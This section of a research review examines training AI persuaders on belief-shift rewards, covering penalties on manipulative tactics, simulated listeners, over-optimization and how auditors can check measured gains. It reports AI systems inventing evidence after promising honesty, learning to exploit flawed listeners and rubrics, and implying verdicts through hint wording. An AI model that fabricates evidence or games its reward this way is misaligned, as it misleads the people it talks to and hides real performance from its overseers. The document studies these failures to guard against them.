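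### Penalties on persuasive tactics

The simplest way to discourage these methods is to forbid them in the persuader's instructions. Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutor definitions of all 42 strategies and prohibited the 11 misaligned ones. Before any training, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies the prosecutor used per game by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger. They then fine-tuned the models on 614 conversations that contained no misaligned strategies. When another model, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote those conversations, the reductions were 45% and 16%.

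The improvement faded once the researchers trained the models for belief shift, though the models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat more honest. In one game, the prosecutor noted in its reasoning that it would make no false claims, then told the court that a letter had a particular date and that someone had checked it against estate records. Neither detail was in the evidence. These results are a reason for caution about the conspiracy experiments, where the accuracy instruction worked on a model that nobody was training to persuade.

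Wei and colleagues had more success when they changed the reward. They subtracted 0.3 for each of the 11 misaligned strategies the auditor found in a game, so using three would cancel almost everything a prosecutor could gain from a juror who started at 0.1. After 200 steps, the models used 57% and 55% fewer of these strategies. Models that had first imitated GPT-5.4-mini used 72% and 60% fewer. Coercion declined more than distortion.

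The penalty limited how persuasive the prosecutor became. Penalised training increased the juror's shift in belief by about a quarter, whereas unpenalised training increased it by 76% for the smaller model and more than doubled it for the larger. When penalised training started from GPT-5.4-mini's examples, the increases were 31% and 49%. Honest persuasion could still be effective. In the case of the sailor's clothes, a prosecutor trained with the penalty used the real evidence and brought the juror's belief to 0.82 by the second speech.

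The penalty also has a loophole because it counts false information once per game, however many facts the prosecutor invents. Suppose an honest conversation gains 0.45, one with a single invented fact gains 0.70, and one with six gains 0.86. The prosecutor then gains 0.16 more by inventing six facts instead of one, with no further penalty.

| Conversation | No penalty | 0.3 if anything is invented | 0.1 per invention | 0.3 per invention |
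|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| One invented fact | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Six invented facts | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.26 | −0.94 |

With the single penalty, the conversation with six inventions scores highest, so a persuader that is going to lie does best by lying a lot. At 0.1 per invention, the conversation with one well-chosen lie scores highest. Honesty scores highest only in the last column, but a penalty that large makes the auditor's mistakes do more damage. If the auditor wrongly flags one true claim in twenty, an honest explanation with twenty claims loses 0.3 on average, and the persuader learns to say vague things that nobody can check.

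The persuader may also learn what the auditor overlooks. In the courtroom game, the same model played the juror, applied the penalty and measured the improvement. People reviewed its verdicts on 30 conversations, some from models trained with the penalty, and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. That is reassuring, but the reviewers saw the verdicts before making their own judgments, which may have made them more likely to agree.

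There is no complete list of evidence outside the courtroom. A trainer could supply a set of sources about trees and treat any factual claim that goes beyond them as invented, but this would penalise some true claims. Someone must also decide which tactics to penalise. Wei and colleagues' list of acceptable strategies includes compliments, appeals to fear, time pressure and telling people things that confirm what they already believe. A trainer who wanted listeners to weigh the evidence for themselves would probably penalise several of these.

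### Whether a true belief justifies the means

Some people would accept a few lies in return for more accurate beliefs. If a parent has a child vaccinated because an assistant made up a statistic, the vaccine works just as well. Few people mind when teachers tell pupils, falsely, that electrons circle the nucleus like planets.

The teacher's picture, however, is a simplification that later lessons can refine, and the teacher could readily admit this. The persuader can't refine an invented experiment, only withdraw it. Until it does, the listener holds a true belief on false grounds. Most philosophers would not count that as knowledge, and the listener is likely to give up the belief when someone examines those grounds.

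Suppose the invented birch experiment raises a listener's credence in a true statement from 0.40 to 0.80. By Bayes' rule, they treated the evidence as six times as likely if the statement is true as if it is false. When they learn that the experiment never happened, they should go back to 0.40. They may go lower, because people often lie when they have no good argument. If the listener thinks such a lie is half as likely in support of a true statement as in support of a false one, their credence should fall to 0.25. They are then further from the truth than before the conversation, but the persuader has already received its reward.

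Something similar happened in the conspiracy experiments. After the model without safeguards had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief in the theory ended up nearly 6 points lower than at the start. The comparison is imperfect because the second conversation also gave people good reasons to reject the theory, whereas someone correcting the birch story could explain that the experiment was invented but the conclusion is right.

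Pressure leaves the listener with even less than a false argument does, because it gives them no reasons to examine. A person who moved their belief to 0.80 only because an assistant told them to has no basis for resisting when somebody else tells them to move it back.

Lies also remove a safeguard against wrong labels. An honest persuader usually struggles to support a false statement that the trainer has labeled "true", but a dishonest one can invent evidence for it. The conspiracy experiments give a rough idea of how much this safeguard helps, if we treat arguing against a theory as following a correct label and arguing for it as following a wrong one. The accuracy instruction reduced the harm of a wrong label from 11.9 points to 4.8. It also reduced the benefit of a correct label from 12.9 points to 11.2, though this second difference could easily be due to chance.

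Taken at face value, these figures favour the accuracy instruction only if more than about 19% of the labels are wrong, which would be a very high error rate. If the 1.7-point loss is due to chance, the instruction is better whenever any labels are wrong. The calculation includes only how far beliefs moved right after the conversation, so it leaves out what happens when listeners discover a lie and whether they believe the next true thing the assistant tells them.

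## Training against simulated people

The exploits described so far depend on how real people respond. Most training would use simulated listeners, which are models that predict how a person would respond. A persuader can also earn reward with messages that the model wrongly predicts would change a person's beliefs.

Trainers use simulated people because training takes so many conversations. Liu and colleagues ran 64 conversations per update and released the version trained for 60 updates, which took 3,840 conversations. At ten minutes each, those would take real listeners 640 hours. With a thousand conversations per update, 60 updates would take 10,000 hours. The trainer also can't collect the conversations in advance, because each update changes what the persuader says.

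Even a perfect simulation would not fix the earlier problems. For example, it would correctly predict that people move the slider out of politeness, so the persuader would learn to be charming. An imperfect simulation would also make errors that the persuader could learn to exploit.

### Hints trained on human decisions

Shu and colleagues built HD-RL, the closest existing system to a truth-shift reward, and tested it on people. It writes hints to help people judge whether a person or an AI wrote a short social-media post. The researchers took 2,260 Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release and had GPT-5.4 write a version of each, so they knew the right answer for every post.

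The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers on a public website over four months. The volunteers judged whether posts were written by a human or an AI, with hints from three leading models. Each hint began with "Look for" and pointed out a feature of the post, without giving a verdict. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. They recognised 61.2% of the human posts but only 41.2% of the AI posts.

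The researchers then trained a predictor to estimate, from a post and its hints, how likely a person was to answer "AI". On new posts, it predicted 71.0% of individual decisions correctly, compared with 60.8% for a version given only the post, so the hints helped considerably in predicting what people would decide.

Finally, they trained Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to write better hints. It wrote eight sets for each post, and the predictor scored them. Let q be the predicted probability that a person who sees the post and the hints decides correctly. The reward is

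max(1 + ln q, −5).

The reward is the log score plus 1, with a floor of −5 that applies only when q is below about 0.0025. If q is 0.5, the reward is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. If q is 0.9, it is 1 − 0.11 = 0.89. There is no first survey whose score could be subtracted, but the algorithm doesn't need one when it compares hints for the same post. The model also lost 0.001 for each token (a word or part of one), so 100 extra tokens roughly cancelled the gain from raising q from 0.50 to 0.55.

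Training needed about 27,000 of these scores. Each would have required four human decisions, so collecting them from people at the earlier rate would have taken about 20 months.

To test the result, Shu and colleagues randomly assigned 693 people to get hints from one of four versions of Qwen 3.6, each trained differently. The table shows their estimates of how often people were right, adjusted for differences between posts and between participants.

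| What the training rewarded | All posts | AI posts | Human posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted human decisions (HD-RL) | 63.7% | 60.7% | 66.6% |
| Predicted decisions of a simulated participant | 55.1% | 48.2% | 61.8% |
| The model's own correct verdicts | 54.6% | 48.1% | 61.0% |
| An AI judge's preferences | 51.0% | 44.3% | 57.6% |

HD-RL's hints helped people tell AI posts from human posts, beyond making them more likely to answer "AI". With these hints, people answered "AI" for about 61% of AI posts and 33% of human posts, a difference of 27 points. With hints trained on a simulated participant, the difference was 10 points.

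The rise from 51.3% to 63.7% is less certain than it looks, because the two figures come from separate experiments. The randomised comparison supports a gain of about 9 points over the next best version. No group saw the posts without hints, so we can't tell how much any of the hints helped. The original hints may even have done harm, since they often pointed to signs of a human author regardless of who wrote the post.

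### Hints that imply a verdict

HD-RL's hints never state whether an AI or a person wrote a post, but their wording often suggests which. One AI post came with hints to look for "carefully balanced disclaimers", "emotionally calibrated appeals" and "smooth, progressively structured sentences". The hints for a human post mentioned "grammatical awkwardness". Shu and colleagues themselves list "balanced", "calibrated", "smooth" and "structured" as words that suggest an AI, and "awkward" as one that suggests a person. The other versions' hints for the same AI post mostly mentioned things like emotional vulnerability and casual phrasing, which suggest a person.

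People seem to respond to this wording. In the original data, they recognised 65.3% of AI posts when the hints suggested an AI and 37.3% when the hints suggested a person. The researchers caution that this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the hints from differences between the posts.

A rough calculation shows that people could have reached the observed accuracy by following verdicts implied by HD-RL's hints, without learning anything about how AI writes. When the researchers trained the same model to give its own verdicts, it was right on 85.7% of test posts. Suppose the hints implied the right verdict equally often, and people ignored the post and followed the hints 69% of the time. They would then be right about 64% of the time (0.857 × 0.69 + 0.143 × 0.31).

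Readers may still have learned something. One of the hints for the AI post pointed to its use of technical terms without concrete details, which readers could check and might notice in other posts. A simple test would be to show people the hints without the post. If they could still guess the author, the hints would be partly giving away the answer indirectly. The researchers also didn't test people after taking the hints away, so nobody knows whether they had become better judges.

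Shu and colleagues left out explicit verdicts because people tend to anchor on them. But the reward depends only on whether people decide correctly, so it encourages the model to imply the verdict through its choice of adjectives. If the developer only wanted correct decisions, an explicit verdict would probably work better, since anyone who copied the model would be right 85.7% of the time. The researchers don't list this problem among their limitations. They mention only that the log reward penalises very unhelpful hints more heavily than a linear reward would.

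### How well simulated listeners match people

The second row of the table shows the results of a test of whether a language model can replace the volunteers. Shu and colleagues told Qwen 3.6 to act as a participant and collected another 21,263 decisions from it. These were much easier to predict, with the new predictor getting a Brier score of 0.04, compared with 0.18 for the predictor of human decisions (lower is better). But the hints trained on the new predictor helped people less.

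The simulated participant was right 76.4% of the time, far more often than the volunteers. The researchers suspect that the model can already recognise AI text. A truth-shift reward would have the same problem whenever the model playing the listener can already produce the right answer. A model playing someone who thinks trees are made of soil can probably explain photosynthesis, so a vague reminder might be enough to make it give the correct answer. The persuader would then get little training in explaining photosynthesis to a person who has never heard of it.

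A trainer could at least start the simulation from what real people believe. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, found that this matters a great deal. They asked 391 people in the UK about a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after showing them three Reddit comments on each subject. Six language models then simulated each participant, using their starting opinion, familiarity with the subject, demographic details and personality.

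When given people's starting opinions, five of the six models predicted their final opinions with no significant bias in either direction. When the models had to guess the starting opinions too, all six failed this test. Demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. Even with the right starting opinions, the models' predictions for individuals were typically off by 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. The simulated people also changed their opinions more often than real people did, but by smaller amounts.

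Those averages matter less for training than whether the simulation ranks messages correctly, because the algorithm rewards whichever message moves a given listener furthest. Pohl and colleagues asked both participants and models to rank the comments by how convincing they were. The correlation between the two rankings was close to zero for every model (−0.04 to 0.02). This is partly because people disagreed widely with each other, which limits how well any simulation could do. A model may also be moved most by a comment it didn't rank first.

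Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views. In each pair, the original poster had credited only one reply with changing their view. Eight models, playing the poster, judged each reply separately.

Agreement between models and posters, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models were wrong on 41% to 46% of replies, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They were given only what the posters had written, so a simulation with more information might do better. But some errors were systematic. People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. A persuader trained on these models might learn to repeat people's words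 back to them.

The trainer could also make the same simulated listener gullible or stubborn by changing the prompt. When Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite played the poster, 37.6% of its judgements wrongly predicted a change of mind, and 8.0% wrongly predicted none. When it predicted the poster's reaction as an observer, the figures were 8.6% and 38.2%.

Moore built a more structured listener as part of the PersuasionTrace framework. The listener stores a small network of related beliefs, such as "short videos shorten attention spans" and "social media make people stupid". A language model splits each message into separate claims, a formula updates the network, and a language model writes the reply.

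GPT-5.4 rated how human the conversations and belief changes looked on a scale from 0 to 100. It gave the structured listener 81.3, real people 80.0, and ordinary language models playing listeners about 64. Each average covers only 50 conversations, and the judge is a language model. A listener can also look human to a judge without responding to arguments as people do. When Moore measured how accurately each simulation reproduced people's final beliefs and belief changes, the average errors were almost equal, at 0.143 for the structured listener and 0.145 for the ordinary ones.

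### When training finds the mistakes

A simulation that matches people well in ordinary conversations can still be wrong about unusual ones, and training may make the unusual ones common. Moore compared arguments from GPT-5 with a crude persuader that only repeated that the statement was true or false. Ordinary language models acting as listeners moved further in response to the repetition than to the arguments. In one case about internet censorship, a simulated listener moved by 0.003 after GPT-5's arguments and by 0.89 after the repetition. The structured listener generally moved less after the repetition.

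Among six persuaders, the crude one ranked first with one ordinary listener and second with the other, but last with the structured listener. Moore didn't test the repetition on people. It may persuade them a little, but it seems unlikely to beat good arguments by so much.

To see how such a mistake could affect training, suppose repetition gains 0.89 with the simulation and 0.02 with real people, while a proper explanation gains 0.20 with both. At first, the persuader relies on repetition in one in 200 conversations.

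| Conversations that use repetition | Average gain with the simulation | Average gain with people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.203 | 0.199 |
| 50% | 0.545 | 0.110 |
| 100% | 0.890 | 0.020 |

A trainer who validated the simulation before training would find an average error of only 0.004. But training would reinforce the rare conversations that used repetition, because they score so highly. By the end, the simulation would overestimate the gain by 0.87. Over-optimization is when the persuader keeps improving on the learned reward after it has stopped improving on what the reward was meant to measure.

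*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes training agents to carry out a simulated user's requests with software tools. When the simulated user responded in nearly the same way every time, the agent's training reward kept rising, but its performance with a different simulated user rose and then fell. Training with a simulated user whose replies varied more largely prevented the fall.

The closest test with people comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users, while AI judges scored the conversations. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person. Training with it raised the reward, but 283 participants preferred the trained assistant to the original only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. Another simulated user was a model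 fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots, and people preferred the assistant trained with it 58.1% of the time.

In the automated tests, training with a larger simulated user produced a better assistant when the simulator was fine-tuned on human messages, but not when it was a role-playing model. This suggests that trainers can't rely on a more capable role-playing listener to improve the assistant. However, the experiment measured preference rather than accuracy, and the assistants weren't trying to persuade anyone.

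### Reading the listener's internal probabilities

A trainer can estimate a simulated listener's belief from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, instead of asking it for a number. Liu and colleagues do this after every reply. They copy the conversation, add a yes-or-no question to the copy and calculate the probability of "Yes" minus the probability of "No", which gives a score between −1 and 1. Then they delete the copy, so the question never appears in the original conversation.

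They ask whether the persuader has understood the listener's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener feels more open to the proposal than before. The reward for each turn is half the average change in the three scores.

In one test, the persuader was a lab manager who wanted a senior scientist to replicate a result before publishing it. After the manager proposed a specific 30-day plan, the three scores rose from −0.98 to 0.99, from −1.00 to −0.64 and from −0.96 to 1.00. The average change was 1.43, so the reward for that turn was about 0.72.

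The method takes little extra compute, because the listener is already running and each question needs only a one-word answer. A truth-shift version could ask the listener whether most of a tree's dry mass comes from the air and reward movement toward the labeled answer.

But the scores don't behave much like human credences. About 83% were within 0.05 of −1 or 1, so most of the reward comes from sudden switches between "No" and "Yes". A listener like this would give the persuader little practice at moving someone from 0.4 to 0.6, and the trainer couldn't tell justified confidence from overconfidence.

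Liu and colleagues' results also show that a listener's internal answers can differ from its decisions. They trained versions that were rewarded both for getting the listener to agree to a proposal and for raising the listener's internal scores, and they varied the weight on the scores. The best version with a weight of 0.5 won full agreement in 52.5% of test scenarios. The best version with a weight of 1 moved the internal scores just as far but won full agreement in only 30.0%. Asking about the listener's concerns raised the internal scores most, while spelling out a practical plan did most to win agreement.

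If the researchers had relied on the training figures alone, they would have chosen the wrong weight. During training, agreement peaked at 58.3% with a weight of 1 and 52.1% with a weight of 0.5. Between updates 60 and 80 of the run with the higher weight, agreement rose in training but fell from 25.0% to 17.5% in the test scenarios (from 30 of 120 to 21). The fall could be chance, but over-optimization would produce this pattern.

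None of the three questions is about whether the listener feels pressured or whether the persuader's claims are true. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a question about pressure and subtracting its score from the reward, but they haven't tried this or tested the trained persuader on real people.

### Limiting over-optimization

The most direct remedy is to collect new human data during training. Shu and colleagues trained their predictor on hints from other models, then kept it fixed while Qwen learned to write new ones. A trainer could instead pause periodically, show the latest hints to people, and compare their accuracy with the predictor's estimate. If the predictor estimated 80% and people scored 64%, the trainer would know that much of the apparent progress was false and could refit the predictor on the new decisions. This needn't require many people. In the final experiment, the 230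 participants who saw HD-RL's hints were enough to estimate accuracy to within about 3 points.

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) simulates the users of coding assistants. It tests separately whether a simulated user matches recorded sessions and whether it still responds as the real user would when the assistant behaves differently. A simulated listener used to train a persuader needs to pass both tests, because the persuader's behaviour keeps changing during training.

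Several simulated listeners are harder to exploit than one, provided they make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues trained their persuader with one listener and tested it with two others. It won full agreement from one in 75% of scenarios and from the other in 45%, more often than the untrained comparison models did. That makes it less likely that the persuader had only learned one model's quirks. But Chen and colleagues found that language models agree with each other considerably more than with people, so a tactic that works on several models may exploit a mistake they share.

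Averaging the predictions of five listeners reduces the typical error by 55% if their errors are independent, but by only about 18% if the errors have a correlation of 0.6. At that correlation, averaging a hundred listeners reduces it by only 22%. HD-RL's predictor is an average of five small networks, but all five learned from the same decisions, so they probably share many errors. *MIMESIS* (2026) tests trained agents on a panel of nine simulated users. It acknowledges that models from different families may have the same biases and that nobody has tested whether its results transfer to people.

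It helps to test the persuader with a simulated listener that learned from human behaviour. In experiments by Suh and colleagues, assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse with the simulated user that had learned from human messages, and they had also disappointed real people. A trainer could reserve such a listener for testing and stop training when the persuader's score with it begins to fall.

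Trainers can also limit how far the persuader drifts from the original model, since the simulation is most reliable on the kinds of text it has been checked against. HD-RL and Liu and colleagues' system both subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the trained model's choices become less like the original's. The right size for the penalty is hard to choose. Suppose the original Qwen is equally likely to write two sets of hints of the same length, one with q = 0.9 and the other with q = 0.5. With HD-RL's penalty weight of 0.04, the best policy under the formula writes the first set more than two million times as often as the second. With a weight of 0.4, it would write the first set only about four times as often, which would limit exploitation but also slow real improvement.

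Drift is also a poor measure of harm. Changing "casual" to "calibrated" in a hint might add little drift but let the reader infer that an AI wrote the post. Liu and colleagues used a similar penalty in all their runs, including the one where test performance fell as training performance rose.

The final test has to use people, whatever the trainer does during training. It needs a control group and questions that people answer unaided, both of which the HD-RL experiment lacked. If the trainer used an earlier human test to choose which version to keep, the final test also needs new participants. With a standard error of about 1.6 points, as in the HD-RL group, the highest-scoring of 20 equally good versions would look about 3 points better than it was.

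## Checking whether a measured gain is real

Suppose a developer reports that people end up 15 points closer to the truth label, on a scale from 0 to 100, when they retake a survey right after talking with its persuader. An auditor from outside the training team has the transcripts and enough money to recruit new participants. The auditor wants to know how much of the 15 points is a lasting change in belief, and whether the persuader produced that change by acceptable means.

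### The order of the checks

Before seeing any results, the auditor writes down which version of the persuader and which statements the audit covers, and what would count as failing. It makes sense to start with existing records, because examining them takes little effort and can end the audit in a day. The checks that need new participants come next, and the follow-up survey comes last because it takes a month.

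| Step | Check | What a bad result means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recompute the average with the original mix of statements, counting listeners who left | The persuader gained by favouring easy questions or easily moved people |
| 2 | Ask experts to label a sample of the statements again | Some of the gain is movement toward errors |
| 3 | Read transcripts for invented evidence and pressure | The persuader reached true beliefs by unacceptable means |
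| 4 | Run new conversations with real people and a control group | The simulated listener was wrong, or people would have moved anyway |
| 5 | Vary the hints in the second survey | People changed their answers more than their beliefs |
| 6 | Use equal numbers of true and false statements, and compare confidence with accuracy | People became too doubtful, too credulous or too sure |
| 7 | Ask new questions without the AI, and test how people respond to wrong advice | People memorised an answer or learned to defer |
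| 8 | Survey both groups again after a month | The change was temporary |

Wrong labels and invented evidence are reasons to reject the gain, however large. The control group's change, politeness and forgetting only reduce the gain, so the auditor can adjust for them and check how much of it remains.

The auditor has to read the transcripts because survey scores don't reveal fabrication. In the courtroom experiment by Wei and colleagues, the prosecutor invented more and more evidence during training, but someone who saw only the juror's probabilities would have thought the training was going well.

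Some results are more informative together. If the gain lasts a month but listeners can't say where most of a burning log's mass goes, they have probably memorised the answer about trees without understanding it. If the linear gain is positive but the Brier gain is negative, the persuader has made people more confident than their accuracy justifies.

The auditor can also test the audit by planting a fault and checking whether the audit catches it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave an AI judge known biases so that they could tell when a model in training began to exploit those biases. An auditor could instruct a copy of the persuader to flatter listeners and give no reasons. If that copy passes the audit, the real persuader's pass is very little evidence that its measured gain is real.

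### From 15 points to 3.2

In the invented case, the control group talked with an AI about an unrelated topic and still moved 4 points toward the truth. An experiment with hints suggests allowing 3 points for politeness. In the follow-up survey, participants had kept 40% of their gain, similar to what *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports after one month.

| Adjustment | Points left | Assumption |
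|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | The labels are right and nobody is missing |
| Subtract the control group's change | 15 − 4 = 11 | Without the persuader's arguments, both groups would have changed equally |
| Allow for politeness | 11 − 3 = 8 | The control group's change includes none of this politeness |
| Multiply by retention | 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 | The 40% describes how belief fades, apart from politeness |

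Subtracting the control group's change is the safest of these adjustments if the auditor assigned people at random and few of them left. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 14.6 points among people who discussed it with an AI and by 1.4 points in the control group. More people dropped out of the discussion group (5.1%) than the control group (2.4%), but the estimated effect was still 12.5 points when the researchers counted everyone who left as unchanged.

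The allowance for politeness is much less certain, and it can overlap with the control group's change. If 1 of the control group's 4 points came from goodwill toward a friendly AI, subtracting the full 3 points for politeness counts that goodwill twice, and the remaining gain should be 9 points instead of 8.

Another experiment by Costello and colleagues suggests a way to check the allowance. They told one version of the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoning. It still said that the theory was false, but it used stories and emotional appeals instead. Belief in the theory fell by 3.8 points with this version and by 10.9 with the ordinary one. Politeness toward an AI that merely takes a side probably explains no more than about a third of the ordinary version's effect, because the 3.8 points also include regression to the mean and any sincere response to the stories and appeals.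 Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so it could easily have missed a 3-point effect.

Retention is the largest adjustment and the easiest to get wrong. The auditor calculated the 40% from survey answers, so it may describe the 11 reported points rather than the 8 points of belief. In that case, the groups differed by 4.4 points in the follow-up survey. If the politeness had worn off by then, all 4.4 points are belief, and an auditor who reports 3.2 has subtracted the politeness effect twice. If people were still adding 3 points to please the researchers, only 1.4 points are belief. The auditor's 3.2 is right only if politeness and belief fade at the same rate.

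It is therefore better to compare the two groups directly after a month than to multiply. For that survey, the auditor can have a different organisation ask the questions and can vary the hints again. The auditor still has to read the result alongside the other checks, because a lasting gain of 3.2 points could consist entirely of memorised answers.

### How many people the audit needs

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group to detect a difference of δ points:

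n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's answers. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ, z₂ is 0.84. If σ is 25, then n = 2 × 2.8² × 625/δ² = 9,800/δ².

| Difference to detect | People per group | Recruits per group if 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 11 points, right after the conversation | 81 | – |
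| 4.4 points, after a month | 506 | 723 |
| 3.2 points, after a month | 957 | 1,367 |
| 1.4 points, after a month | 5,000 | 7,143 |

The number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference to be detected, so detecting a 3.2-point difference takes nearly twelve times as many people as detecting an 11-point one. Allowing for dropout, the smaller difference requires 2,734 recruits across the two groups. At ten minutes each, their conversations would take about 456 hours.

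A standard deviation of 25 is realistic, since it was 24.6 after the ordinary conversation in the first experiment in *Just the Facts*. The auditor needs somewhat fewer people if the analysis adjusts for each person's first answer, as Costello and colleagues did. Their second experiment, with about 350 people per group, had 80% power to detect a difference of 4.6 points, whereas the formula above gives 5.3.

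An auditor who followed up only 81 people per group to save money would detect a true difference of 3.2 points about 13% of the time. The measured difference would have to reach 7.7 points to be significant, so any effect the auditor did detect would look more than twice as large as it was. If a study of that size found no significant effect after a month, that would be very weak evidence that there was none.

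### When a check becomes part of the reward

A check, like any measure, can lose its value once it becomes part of the reward. If the trainer rewards correct answers to the question about the burning log, the persuader can earn the reward by mentioning burning logs in every conversation, whether or not listeners understand anything about trees.

Trainers have met the same problem with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge uses to score an answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions, using a weaker judge to compute the reward. Three stronger models checked whether the model deserved the credit it had newly gained on individual criteria. During training, the share of this new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75%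 on science questions.

A more accurate judge reduced these errors, and the share of wrong credits stopped rising. But the rubric was also faulty. On medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while the same judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also less accurate and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% was for checking for errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it can mislead. Their evidence comes from AI judges and a single training run per setting, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

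Changing the criteria during training helps somewhat. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random subset of each rubric's criteria at every training step. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on the full rubrics, its score from a stronger judge on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak, even as the training judge's score kept rising. With about half the criteria removed at each step, the fall was 16.4 points, so the model was still exploiting the rubric, but more slowly.

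A trainer could, in the same way, rotate the questions that listeners answer, but would have to score all the conversations being compared on the same questions. The trainer also needs to rotate questions that test the same idea together. Suppose three questions each ask about carbon leaving something as gas, and the trainer drops each one independently with probability 0.5. At least one will remain 87.5% of the time, so the persuader can still earn reward by mentioning that one idea.

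Keeping some measures out of training altogether is a more reliable protection. The trainer might reward the immediate gain in Brier score and penalise tactics that one model detects, while the auditor uses a different model, new questions and a later survey. The auditor's measures should differ from the trainer's in kind as well as wording, because a persuader that has learned to charm people into moving one slider will probably do the same with another.

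### Reusing an audit

Audit results can influence training even if the training algorithm never receives them, because the developer sees them and can act on them. If a developer submits ten versions that have no effect, and the auditor runs a two-sided test on each at the 5% level, there is a 22% chance that at least one will show a significant gain. The auditor can correct for that by setting a stricter threshold. Correction is harder when the developer uses each result to design the next version.

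Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose limiting what the developer learns from each check against the test set. Their method compares a result on the training data with the corresponding result on the test data. The developer learns only that the two are close or, if they differ, sees the test result with random noise added. A fixed test set can then support a very large number of checks, but only a limited number where the results differ, because those checks reveal most of the information about the test set.

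An audit of a persuader recruits new people each time, but it may reuse the statements and transfer questions. A developer who has seen the burning-log question can then train a persuader to prepare anyone for it, including new participants.

Reusing test questions is riskier when developers see several scores. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, simulated a developer trying to exploit four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two existing models. When the feedback revealed only new records in the overall score, the developer's final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials. This happened in 95% of trials when the feedback revealed the separate task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had clearly beaten.

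These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi don't claim that ordinary developers do the same. They cite an analysis of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting from normal reuse of test data. A developer who sees an occasional audit result is probably more like a contestant in those competitions than like the simulated attacker. A training algorithm that received audit scores after every batch of conversations would be much more like the attacker.

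An auditor with eight checks should therefore report only whether the persuader passed overall. But a developer who hears only "failed" doesn't know what to fix. The auditor could keep several sets of questions, use a new set for each audit, and release the old set with detailed results afterward. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) similarly recommends that people who run repeated competitions turn each used test set into a practice set.

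New questions are expensive, though. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a cautious formula for the total number of test items needed when every round uses a new set:

T ln(2T/δ)/(2ε²)

In this formula, T is the number of rounds, ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the chance of exceeding it in any round. To keep a score between 0 and 1 within 0.05 of its true value with 95% confidence, one audit needs about 740 independent items, and ten audits need about 12,000. Few subjects have that many good questions about settled facts, so an auditor would have to accept larger errors or fewer audits.

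### One combined reward or a separate veto

A developer could add these checks together into a single reward, or keep the truth-shift reward simple and reject any result that fails a check.

The main argument for a combined reward is that it gives the model more to learn from. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) reports that extra components help stabilise early training, when a model seldom succeeds at the main task. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) combines a reward for correct answers with penalties for two known exploits. A combined reward can also penalise a serious fault, such as a forged experiment, more than a minor one, such as a single unnecessary compliment.

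But a model can earn the easy parts of a combined reward without the hard ones. In the code study, the total rose mostly because programs had the right format, while the reward for working programs improved little. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent trained on a weighted sum of rewards. The agent could earn each one independently, so it could score well without meeting all the criteria for a good agent.

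The table shows how this could happen with a persuader. The developer either adds a bonus when a conversation contains no detected falsehood, or sets the reward to zero when it contains one.

| Conversation | Gain | Gain plus 0.3 for passing | Gain plus 1 for passing | Gain with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest explanation | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| Friendly talk with little content | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
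| Invented experiment | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1.02 | 0.12 |

With the small bonus, the invented experiment still gets the highest reward. With the large bonus, the honest explanation does, but the friendly talk also gets an above-average reward, so the update makes empty conversations more likely. With the veto, only the honest explanation gets an above-average reward.

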